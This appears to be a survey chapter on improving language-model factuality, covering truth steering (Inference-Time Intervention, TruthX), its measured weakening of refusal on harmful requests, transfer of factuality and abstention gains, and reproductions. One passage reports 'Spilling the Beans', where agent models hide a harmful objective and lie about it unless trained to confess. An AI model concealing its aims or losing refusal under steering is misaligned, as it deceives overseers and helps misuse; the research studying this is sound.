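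## Side effects of steering a model's internal activations towards truth

In Glazer and colleagues' experiments, steering a model away from creativity made it more accurate on trivia. Other researchers have steered models directly towards truth, which can weaken the models' general language ability and make them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The size of these effects depends on how the researchers find the steering direction and how strongly they steer.

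### Finding and applying a truthfulness direction

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) starts from the idea that a model can represent the right answer internally and still give a wrong one. Probes that read the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, were about 40 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA than the model's own answers. Part of that gap arises because a probe only has to tell true from false, which random guessing would get right half the time.

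To find a direction, they ran 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA through the model, each with a label of true or false, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained a separate probe on each head. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. The researchers kept the 48 best heads and, for each one, subtracted its average activation on false answers from its average on true answers. Scaled to a length of one, the result is that head's truthfulness direction, θ. As the model generates each token, a program adds this to the output of each chosen head:

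α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the steering strength. Li and colleagues used α = 15, which shifts each head's activations by 15 standard deviations, far outside their normal range.

When 5% of the questions were used to find the directions, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1% in LLaMA-7B and from 55.6% to 88.6% in Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained for chat. But both models became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity, converted from the paper's cross-entropy figures, rose from about 8.7 to 11.9 in LLaMA-7B and from about 14 to 29 in Vicuna. Vicuna's answers also became less informative, and LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often as the steering strength α increased.

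Steering raised LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, from 35.7% to 40.2%. Li and colleagues think this is probably because MMLU's questions resemble TruthfulQA's. A developer who checked only MMLU would therefore miss that the model had become worse at ordinary text.

TruthX, a 2024 method by Zhang, Yu and Feng, trains a second network, an autoencoder, to separate the part of an activation that concerns truth from the part that carries meaning. It then shifts the first part in a truthful direction. According to *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024), TruthX worked best on multiple-choice questions with Llama-2-7B when it edited ten layers at a strength of 4.5. Because the method separates truth from meaning, it does not specifically protect refusal.

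### Why a direction can carry other behaviours

The average difference between two sets of examples reflects every systematic difference between them. A direction fitted to TruthfulQA, which counts "no comment" as truthful, may therefore include a tendency to decline to answer as well as a tendency to be right.

Better examples would not remove the problem entirely, because a model can use the same components for several purposes. Suppose r is a direction of length one that represents refusal, h is the model's activation and v is the steering direction. After steering at strength α, the refusal component is

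r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

Steering along the truth direction v changes the activations' component along the refusal direction r unless the two directions are at right angles. For example, if r·v is −0.4, each unit of steering strength lowers the refusal component by 0.4. If a harmful request starts with a component of 2, it falls to 1.2 at strength 2 and 0.8 at strength 3. A model that refuses whenever the component is above 1 would therefore refuse at strength 2 and comply at strength 3, even though the component falls at a constant rate.

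A probe's accuracy can't reveal such an overlap. Huang points out that a feature that predicts truth is only a candidate for intervention. He recommends three controls: matched statements with reversed labels, paraphrases that keep the fact, and random directions of the same size. Li and colleagues tested a random direction and found that it left LLaMA-7B's truthfulness almost unchanged, at 32.3%, so their gain did not come from disruption alone.

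### Truthfulness and refusal in one model

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) measured both truthfulness and refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX each improved the model's TruthfulQA scores but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

The team then looked for a single direction with the same trade-off. They trained the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions using LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable update to a weight matrix W. In its smallest form, rank one, the update changes a layer's output from Wx to Wx + b(a·x), where a and b are learned vectors. The change lies along b for every input x, and the team treated b as a hallucination direction. Steering the opposite way should make the model more truthful.

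In the results table, the columns for AdvBench and StrongReject, two collections of harmful requests, give the share of responses that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. A strength of −1 steers towards hallucination.

| Strength towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | AdvBench, unsafe (%) | StrongReject, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
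| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Accuracy rises fairly steadily after strength 1, but refusal stays high through strength 2 and then falls sharply. The threshold in the example above would produce this pattern if most of the harmful requests crossed it between strengths 2 and 4. A developer who stopped at strength 2 would have a model that still refuses nearly all harmful requests, but would get only 1.2 of the 11.7 points of accuracy available at strength 5. A strength between 2 and 3 may be a better compromise, but the table doesn't cover that range.

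Even the low figures at strength 2 may understate the risk. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, then tested them on harmful ones. With one common method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety score on plain harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. When the same kind of request included wording designed to get around refusal, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. This result shows that a model can pass a standard safety test after steering and still have become much easier to misuse, although the study did not test steering towards truth.

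There are reasons for caution about Mahmoud and colleagues' curve too. Their direction comes from training the model to give wrong answers, and it isn't obvious that the exact opposite of that change is truthfulness. A large push in any direction may also disrupt refusal, so a random direction of equal size would be a useful comparison. The starting accuracy of 14.4% is oddly low, since the same paper reports 34.8% for the untuned model on the single-answer multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The scoring evidently differs, so the gain of 11.7 points is hard to compare with gains elsewhere.

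### The evidence for shared attention heads

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and measured how the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer changed. If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, the head's score is 0.4, so it raises the probability of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. They repeated the procedure with harmful requests, comparing a refusal with a compliant reply.

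Some attention heads that favoured wrong answers also favoured refusals. Steering towards truth reduced the influence of both groups. When the researchers suppressed the 20 heads with the most overlap in the untuned model and increased the relative contribution of heads not involved in refusal, the model complied with far more harmful requests.

This last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose the heads partly for their role in supporting refusal, so suppressing them was bound to weaken refusal. A more revealing test would suppress only the heads that favour wrong answers and play no part in refusal. If accuracy rose and refusal did not weaken, the trade-off would be avoidable, at least in this model.

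### Protecting refusal during training

The proposed remedy tries to separate the two functions inside the shared heads. Mahmoud and colleagues passed the heads' output through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They discarded the features that correlated with hallucination and kept those related to refusal. The remaining features define a refusal subspace, a set of directions that later training should leave unchanged.

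At each training step, a program computes the gradient g, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, and removes the part of it that lies in the refusal subspace:

g⊥ = g − (projection of g onto the refusal subspace)

If the gradient is (3, 4) and refusal lies along the second axis, the update becomes (3, 0). Training can still improve the model, but only in ways that don't directly change the protected directions.

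The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on common-sense questions with and without this protection. In a harder test, they added 10% harmful instructions with compliant answers to the common-sense data. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of common sense, reading and sentiment.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | AdvBench, unsafe (%) | StrongReject, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 67.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
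| Ordinary LoRA | 76.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Protected | 75.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary LoRA, with harmful data | 75.4 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| Protected, with harmful data | 73.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The protected method's more impressive result came on the harder test, where it kept unsafe responses below 5% while accuracy fell by about two points. However, it used 200 extra harmful prompts from another benchmark, so it had information about harmful requests that ordinary LoRA lacked.

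But none of this training was meant to make the model more truthful. Protected training without harmful data raised the multiple-choice TruthfulQA score from 34.8% to 36.5%, a small gain compared with that from steering. The remedy protects refusal during ordinary fine-tuning, but it is not yet known whether it can also protect refusal when a developer steers the model strongly towards truth.

### H-Neurons and the opposite prediction

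*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) links hallucination to over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying a request ahead of truth or safety. If this is right, reducing hallucination should make a model refuse harmful requests more often.

Researchers gathered 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times. They measured how much each neuron in the feedforward layers (the processing blocks that follow the attention heads) contributed to its layer's output while the model answered. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these measurements, with a penalty for using many neurons, and it selected fewer than one in a thousand. In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected neurons identified wrong answers to new trivia questions with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the same number of random neurons.

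Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow a misleading passage, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Smaller factors generally made these behaviors less likely, though not in every model or at every setting.

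The effect was modest, with an average slope of 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If those figures are percentage points per unit of scaling, switching the neurons off would reduce compliance by only two or three points. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to control hallucination while keeping a model helpful.

A retest casts doubt on whether suppressing these neurons even makes a model more accurate. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. The neurons again predicted errors, but switching them off in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons in the same layers were switched off. Their scoring counted refusals as errors, so the model may have become more cautious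 rather than less knowledgeable, which would fit the over-compliance account. They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons that weren't selected. The selected neurons seem to belong to larger groups, and a search using different questions might select other members.

### What would reconcile the two findings

Mahmoud and colleagues pushed activations a long way along one direction learned from popular misconceptions, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled very few neurons, chosen for their link to failures of recall. The safety tests also differed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to under 1% of AdvBench requests before steering, so it could hardly become safer on that test. Gao and colleagues combined harmful requests with prompts designed to overcome refusal, which left more room for improvement.

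The two teams also had different ideas of what a more truthful model should do. Mahmoud and colleagues' definition of truthfulness includes not withholding harmless information, and steering a model towards that could plausibly weaken refusal. Reducing over-compliance would instead make a model question or decline more requests of every kind. Either change can reduce false statements, but they would have opposite effects on safety.

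Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned, and counted ignoring the passage as hallucination. The steering worked and largely preserved fluency, general test scores and accuracy on questions without a passage, but it also made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant passages. Gao and colleagues would call a model that follows a false passage over-compliant, so steering that reduces hallucination by Goyal and Daumé's definition increases the behaviour that Gao and colleagues blame for another kind of hallucination.

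Inference-Time Intervention made LLaMA-7B say "I have no comment" more often but made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse fewer harmful requests, so willingness to answer can't explain everything. To find out whether the two kinds of intervention really have opposite effects, researchers would need to apply both to the same model, at strengths that produce equal gains in correct answers, and run the same safety tests on each. They would also need to count declined questions separately.

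Model size may matter too. The detailed results for truth steering come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and Goyal and Daumé tested nothing larger. Gao and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model and found that their larger models were generally less sensitive to the intervention.

### Limiting the loss of general ability

One way to control side effects is to set a limit on them before choosing how strongly to steer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours, including hallucination and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, he chose the strength with the largest effect among those that appeared to lower scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three general tests. He then checked each choice on new questions.

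When the limit on lost ability was 1 point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still worked and stayed within the limit on new questions. This rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5. The effect on behaviour carried over well to the new questions, so settings usually failed because they reduced ability more than the first test had indicated. Even settings that passed could harm abilities outside the three protected tests. These figures cover all seven behaviours, so hallucination alone may be easier or harder to steer safely.

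Another option is to steer during training. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) treats hallucination as a character trait, as it does sycophancy. Lambert explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of the trait, generates responses with and without the trait, and takes the difference between their average activations. Subtracting this vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, which is useful if fine-tuning has made the model hallucinate more.

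The Anthropic team found that subtracting the hallucination vector after training could lower MMLU scores. They had more success adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the push towards hallucination that the training data would otherwise teach, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the model's weights to change in that direction. The resulting models acquired less of the tendency to hallucinate and kept more of their general knowledge. However, this method prevents new training from making hallucination worse, which is easier than making an existing model more truthful. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

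## Whether gains carry over to new topics, datasets and kinds of task

How much of a factuality gain carries over depends partly on how different the test is from the training data. The table shows five degrees of difference for a model tuned on long answers about scientists.

| Distance | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| New questions | Scientists who did not appear in training |
| New topics | Long answers about rivers or treaties |
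| New dataset | Another team's long-answer questions, scored by a different checker |
| New form | One-word answers, or summaries of a supplied document |
| New behaviour | Admitting an earlier mistake when asked |

Many published tests change only the questions, as Tian and colleagues' biography test of FactTune did. The evidence on transfer to new topics and new datasets of short questions is reasonable, though nearly all of it comes from small models. There is little evidence on transfer to new forms of task, and hardly any on transfer to new behaviours.

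### The generalisation gap

A common measure of transfer is the generalisation gap:

gap = score on familiar data − score on unseen data

A small gap looks like good transfer, but a method that barely changes the model will also have a small gap. Suppose two methods produce these scores:

| | Familiar data | Unseen data | Gap | Gain on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 50 | 48 | 2 | |
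| Method A | 52 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Method B | 75 | 63 | 12 | 15 |

Method B's gap between familiar and unseen data is six times Method A's, but B is still a much better choice for unseen data. Subtracting the untuned model's gap from B's leaves 10 points, the difference between B's gains on familiar data (25) and unseen data (15). The gap therefore shows only how much of a gain was lost on unseen data. Dividing the unseen gain by the familiar gain gives the share that carried over, which is 60% for B and 100% for A, but this share also means little without the size of the gain.

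Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used the gap to compare several kinds of preference tuning on LLaMA-7B. They tuned for general helpfulness and safety, so the results are weak evidence about factuality tuning itself, but they illustrate well how the gap can mislead. ORPO, one of the methods, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in a single step. The first three columns of scores give the percentage of answers that a judge model rated at least as factual as a reference answer. The last gives the percentage of summaries that a classifier labelled factual. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1.

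| Training | AlpacaFarm (familiar) | AlpacaEval (unseen) | Gap | Harder instructions (unseen) | Summaries (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 76.1 | 62.0 | 14.1 | 75.8 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 77.9 | 63.4 | 14.5 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| KTO | 78.3 | 65.8 | 12.5 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| ORPO | 80.3 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 77.1 | 82.9 |

(The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for PPO, so the table omits it.)

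Supervised fine-tuning has the second-smallest gap on AlpacaEval but the lowest score. ORPO has the largest gap but the second-highest score. Anyone who chose a method by its gap would prefer supervised fine-tuning to DPO and ORPO, although both did better on the unseen questions.

The gap also depends on how hard each test is. DPO and KTO scored higher on the harder instructions than on the familiar ones, which gives them a negative gap. The reference answers probably explain this more than the models do, since a weak reference is easy to match. The summary score is a worse problem because it comes from a different kind of test. Janiak and colleagues subtract it from the AlpacaFarm score, and the result has no clear meaning.

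### New questions and new topics

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, ran one of the few experiments that test new topics separately from new questions. Their method applies KTO to both whole answers and single sentences. An answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. Each training round used 30 questions from each of LongFact's 38 topics.

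After three rounds of training on all 38 topics, Gemma-2B's F1@100 on new questions rose from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of that gain came from longer answers. The average answer grew from 66.8 claims to 135.1, while claim precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The longer answers were appropriate, since the prompts asked for as much detail as possible. But multiplying these averages suggests that while supported claims rose from about 52 to 108 per answer, unsupported ones also nearly doubled, from about 15 to 28.

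To test whether gains carry over to new topics, Huang and Chen trained the model on factuality data from 19 topics in a single round, then tested it on those topics and on the other 19.

| Training of Gemma-2B | F1@100, 19 seen topics | F1@100, 19 unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| With general preference data | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| With factuality data from the seen topics | 76.5 | 72.2 |

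Compared with the second row, which is the fairer baseline, the factuality data added 7.0 points on seen topics and 4.0 on unseen ones, so 57% of the gain carried over. Compared with the first row, the final model gained 14.5 points on seen topics and 10.9 on unseen ones. That puts the share at three-quarters, but it overstates the transfer because about half of the gain comes from general preference data, which had no special connection to the 19 topics. The last row appears to include that data too, because a model trained on factuality data without it became repetitive and scored only 61.3.

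It is less clear what carried over, because the topic test reports only F1@100, which rises when a model writes more supported claims, even if its precision stays the same. Much of the gain seems to have come from length, since the fully trained model's biographies grew from 27.4 claims to 51.7 while their precision rose only from 57.0% to 59.8%. Amatya and colleagues have since retested the method on common benchmarks.

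*Mask-DPO* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines what kind of training data helps most with unfamiliar topics. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred answer, including its false sentences, and lowers the probability of everything in the rejected one, including its true sentences. Mask-DPO leaves those false and true sentences out of the calculation. With it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's factuality score rose from 49.2% to 77.5% on test questions whose topics were absent from training. On a separate dataset of biographies, its FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The two tests use different checkers, so the difference between gains of 28 and 9 points is only a rough guide to how much of the improvement is lost on a new dataset.

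Gu and colleagues then enlarged the training set in two ways and found that adding topics helped more than adding questions. If that holds generally, a developer who can check only a thousand answers should spread them over as many subjects as possible. It also means that a method can appear to transfer considerably better with one training set than with another of the same size.

### New datasets of the same form

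A new dataset can differ from the training data in subject, wording and difficulty at once. Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, compared a range of methods by training models on three collections of short factual questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ-Open) and testing them on a fourth, LSQA, whose questions are about particular languages.

The next table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy on "known" questions only, those the untuned model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. RLKF is a form of reinforcement learning whose reward reflects what the model appears to know. R-Tuning is the abstention method described earlier, and Inference-Time Intervention is the steering method.

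| Method | Average of the three training datasets (%) | LSQA, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, no tuning | 65.6 | 77.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.5 | 68.1 |
| R-Tuning | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| DPO | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| PPO | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| RLKF | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| UAlign | 70.7 | 79.6 |

PPO and RLKF each beat prompting by about 2.5 points on the training datasets but scored below it on LSQA, by 5.2 and 2.4 points respectively. The other four baselines were worse than prompting on both. Every method scored higher on LSQA than on the training datasets because LSQA's known questions were easier, so every generalisation gap in the table is negative. PPO was therefore less accurate than prompting on LSQA even though its gap alone would suggest that it transferred well.

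UAlign was the only trained method that stayed ahead. It first trains two small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how often the model will be right and how much its answers will vary in meaning (its semantic entropy). Both estimates are added to the prompt, and PPO trains the model to use them when answering. The model may learn how to use a warning about its own uncertainty, a skill that transfers more easily than recalling trivia answers. An ablation fits this explanation. Without the estimate of how often it would be right, the model scored 74.3% on LSQA, below prompting.

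The results for Mistral-7B are less favourable. UAlign scored 76.3% on LSQA, ahead of ordinary prompting at 74.1%, but prompting the model to reason step by step reached 79.2% without any training. PPO and RLKF roughly matched ordinary prompting. Step-by-step prompting did worse than ordinary prompting on Llama, so it isn't a dependable substitute for training, but it belongs in the comparison.

Preference tuning on longer answers can fail in a similar way. F-DPO sharply cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on held-out prompts from the training collection but slightly lowered the model's factuality score on AlpacaEval prompts.

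### From one form to another

A new kind of task is a harder test of transfer because it may require a different skill. Answering questions from memory tests whether the model's claims are true, while summarizing tests whether they match the source document.

Janiak and colleagues' models had seen very little summarisation in training, and at a temperature of 0.1 the preference-tuned models did no better at it than the model with only supervised fine-tuning. All four scored between 82.8% and 83.0%. At a temperature of 1, the model with only supervised fine-tuning fell to 75.8%, while the others scored between 80.5% and 81.2%. Preference tuning seems to have made the summaries less vulnerable to random sampling without making those produced at low temperature any more faithful. Testing only at the higher temperature would therefore show a gain of about five points from preference tuning, even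 though lowering the temperature improved the fine-tuned model by more than that.

An older experiment found that training on an artificial task reduced hallucination on realistic ones. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023), Jones and colleagues had models pick out names from a supplied list, because a program can check those answers instantly, whereas checking a meeting summary is slow. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a system message, a string of numerical vectors placed before the prompt. They then reused it on three realistic tasks, including meeting summaries and clinical reports. Hallucination fell in both of the 13-billion-parameter models they tested.

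Fine-tuning the whole model on the names task instead could increase hallucination on the real tasks. Full fine-tuning leaves far more room to learn things that help only with lists of names. The models are now several generations old, but the result is a warning that the same training data can help broadly or do harm, depending on which part of the system it changes.

There is less evidence on whether gains carry over between short and long answers. Xue and colleagues trained and tested on short answers only, and they list biographies and other long texts as future work. Huang and Chen restricted their factuality training to long answers about specific objects. Neither experiment can settle whether models that are more accurate in short answers are also more accurate in long ones, which Wei and colleagues left open with SimpleQA.

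### Whether abstention carries over

Abstention needs its own tests, because a model's gains can appear to transfer when it is only declining to answer more often everywhere. In one discouraging case, UCPO's gain in mathematics did not carry over to general knowledge.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. For an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged its explanation correct. It lost a point for declining an answerable question and earned a point for using the required format. The first test below drew on the same sources as the training data, while the other two are separate benchmarks.

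| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, before → after (%) | Answerable questions declined, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4 → 68.1 | 18.8 → 20.4 |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0 → 40.1 | 15.3 → 16.8 |
| SelfAware | 82.3 → 91.4 | Not reported |

A gain of almost 59 points on Abstain-Test, the familiar data, shrank to about 10 and 9 points on the other datasets. This drop makes the transfer look weaker than it was. The untuned model already declined most of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and training halved the share that it missed. The gain on Abstain-Test is also inflated, because much of it came from a habit that the model could pick up from one demonstration. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untuned model's score there rose from 9.4% to 59.2%.

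On Abstain-QA, correct refusals rose by ten points while false refusals rose by less than two, which is the more convincing sign of a real skill. The SelfAware figures can't support the same conclusion because they leave out the answerable questions.

Gains in abstention can also depend on why a question has no answer. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers in 2.5% of a fine-tuning set with statements of uncertainty. They chose these examples using a mathematical estimate of each one's influence on two kinds of question, those nobody knows the answer to and those with a false premise. Abstention rose most on those two kinds and much less on subjective questions or ones with missing context. Choosing examples this way made training more efficient for the target kinds but also narrower, since rewriting randomly chosen examples gave relatively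 broader gains on the other kinds.

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) compared methods directly across datasets. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a passage and a question and asked whether the passage contained enough information to answer. The questions came from four datasets, and half of the questions were answerable. The team fitted each method to one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and the other three.

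| Method | Same dataset (%) | Other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| LoRA | 91.2 | 68.9 |
| Small network that edits activations | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| Fixed direction in the activations | 82.5 | 80.2 |

LoRA was the best method on familiar data by a wide margin, but it did slightly worse than prompting on other data. The same reversal appeared in three other models. Another method, which reads the model's activations along a fixed direction without altering them, lost only 2.3 points on new datasets. That direction is the average activation on answerable examples minus the average on unanswerable ones.

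Part of LoRA's collapse may come from a badly placed cut-off between answerable and unanswerable questions. For the fixed direction, the researchers reset the cut-off on each new dataset to the median score of its unlabelled questions. This works well when exactly half of the questions are answerable, as they were here by design. The researchers did not adjust LoRA in this way, so it might still have ranked the questions sensibly while calling too many of them answerable or unanswerable. In ordinary use nobody knows the right proportion in advance, so the direction would lose some of its advantage.

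The averages also combine results that vary widely with the choice of training and test datasets. LoRA training on SQuAD 2.0 gave 75.6% on RepLiQA, compared with 87.0% for prompting. Training on the full version of MuSiQue gave 81.3% on the curated version, compared with 58.9% for prompting, but these two versions of one dataset are much more alike than their separate names suggest.

### Training confidence on several datasets

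Training on several datasets may avoid some of this narrowness. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, built HonestyBench from ten sets of factual questions, using five for training and holding out the other five for testing. Before the model answers, their method, EliCal, predicts how likely the answer is to be correct. It freezes the original weights and trains a LoRA add-on with a small output layer.

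EliCal trains the add-on in two stages. In the first, the add-on learns to predict how often the model's sampled answers agree with its most likely one. This needs no answer key, so it can use all 560,000 training questions. In the second, the add-on learns from a much smaller set how often the model is right. The researchers compared this with training on correctness alone.

They scored both methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

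| Method | Questions with correctness labels | Five training datasets | Five unseen datasets | Unseen, without PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1,000 | 73.4 | 77.3 | 70.5 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 78.9 |
| Correctness only | 560,000 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 80.9 |

With PopQA left out, EliCal with 1,000 labels averages 5.5 points lower on unseen data than on familiar data, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the published scores and dataset sizes. The overall average shows no drop because it is weighted by dataset size, and PopQA makes up 43% of the unseen questions. EliCal scored 91.7 on PopQA and between 78 and 80 on the other four unseen datasets.

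The four remaining datasets may be harder to judge, since the model trained on all 560,000 labels shows a drop of about the same size. The drop therefore doesn't mean the training failed to transfer. With 1,000 labels, EliCal leads correctness-only training by 11 points on familiar data and by more than 8 on those four datasets. Most of the advantage carried over, even though the gap of zero was partly an accident of averaging.

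Ni and colleagues note that their unseen datasets resemble the training ones, since all use free-form questions and most draw on Wikipedia, so they also tested on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. EliCal did better there than correctness-only training, even when both used all 560,000 labels, a point at which they had been nearly equal on the ten factual datasets. The model apparently learned something about its own uncertainty in EliCal's first stage that it did not learn from the correctness labels. EliCal does not make the answers more accurate, but a developer could use its confidence scores to withhold doubtful ones.

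### What internal evidence adds

Benchmarks show whether a gain transferred, and studying the model's activations may help explain why. If a model represented truth in biographies and truth in chemistry in unrelated ways, tuning it on one topic would be unlikely to help with the other.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that models have both general and specific representations of truth. Probes fitted to one kind of truth worked on several others but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to please the user. The paper also found directions that separate true from false in every domain tested.

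These findings may seem to conflict, but a small example shows how both can hold. Let g, s and t be directions of length one at right angles to each other, with g standing for truth in general. Suppose the average difference between true and false statements is g + s in biographies, g + t in chemistry and g − s in sycophantic answers. A probe fitted to biographies will use the direction g + s. Multiplying it by each difference shows how well it separates true from false:

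biographies: (g + s)·(g + s) = 2

chemistry: (g + s)·(g + t) = 1

sycophantic answers: (g + s)·(g − s) = 0

The probe works on biographies, less well on chemistry, and fails on sycophantic answers. A probe fitted to the average of the biography and sycophancy differences would use g alone, which gives a separation of 1 in all three domains. Two domains may therefore have something in common even if a probe fails to transfer between them. The probe may have used s because its training data did not penalize doing so.

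The same reasoning may explain Mask-DPO's finding about topics. More questions on one topic would reinforce g and s together, while a new topic would reinforce g alongside something other than s. The reasoning would also fit LoRA's poor results in the passage experiment, since a method with more freedom can make more use of features specific to its training set. Nobody has shown that this happens during factuality tuning, though, and the example is far simpler than a real model.

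Even if a model has a general truth direction, changing it may not make the model more accurate everywhere. The internal evidence makes broad gains more plausible, but only a behavioural test can show that a particular method produces them.

### From factual errors to hidden aims

The widest gap between training and test tasks in this literature is in a study of what models admit. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to give occasional wrong answers to simple questions and then acknowledge the mistake when asked. The researchers then had the models act as agents pursuing a hidden harmful objective alongside an open one, and questioned them about it.

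Models with this training usually confessed their hidden objectives, even under pressure not to. Questioning them detected these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model, which lied. This result is striking because going from trivia to concealed objectives is a much bigger change than going from one set of questions to another. However, the researchers had put the hidden objective in the model's instructions, so the model had a written text to report. An objective picked up during training might be harder for it to describe.

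The experiment also began with admitting factual errors rather than avoiding them. It shows that a habit of admitting such errors can spread to other admissions, but not whether a model that has only learned to make fewer errors becomes more likely to admit those that remain. The MASK results give little reason to assume that it does, since more accurate models were no more honest.

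## What happened when five published methods were retested on common benchmarks

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the teams that designed the methods, each using its own choice of model, test questions, judge and score. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH, and Chen and colleagues' reward for precision and relevance (called FactGRPO in the reproduction). They first repeated each method in its original setup, as far as the released code and data allowed. They then tuned the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method separately and scored every result in the same way. They could not reproduce any method in full, and none made the model substantially more factual in the common test.

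### How KnowRL and FAITH work

KnowRL and FAITH both try to make a model's short answers match what it knows. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains models that reason at length before they answer. After supervised fine-tuning, called a "cold start", reinforcement learning gives the model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and adds or subtracts a point for format. The model can recover up to one point for a wrong answer if its reasoning contains facts that Wikipedia supports.

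Without the format points and the partial credit, a model with probability p of being right can expect

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

points from answering and 1 point from declining, so answering pays only if p is above 2/3. With full partial credit, a wrong answer costs nothing and the threshold falls to 1/2. Either way, the best policy on SimpleQA is to decline almost everything, because the 7-billion-parameter models in these experiments get only a few percent of its questions right.

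In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample six answers to each training question. They treat the model as knowing the answer if at least one of the six is right, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing. This gives four possible states. They describe the relevant state in words in the prompt, because they expect the model to use words more easily than a numerical confidence score. They train the model with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO. In use, one extra model predicts the state for each new question, and another checks the answer against Wikipedia passages and can correct it.

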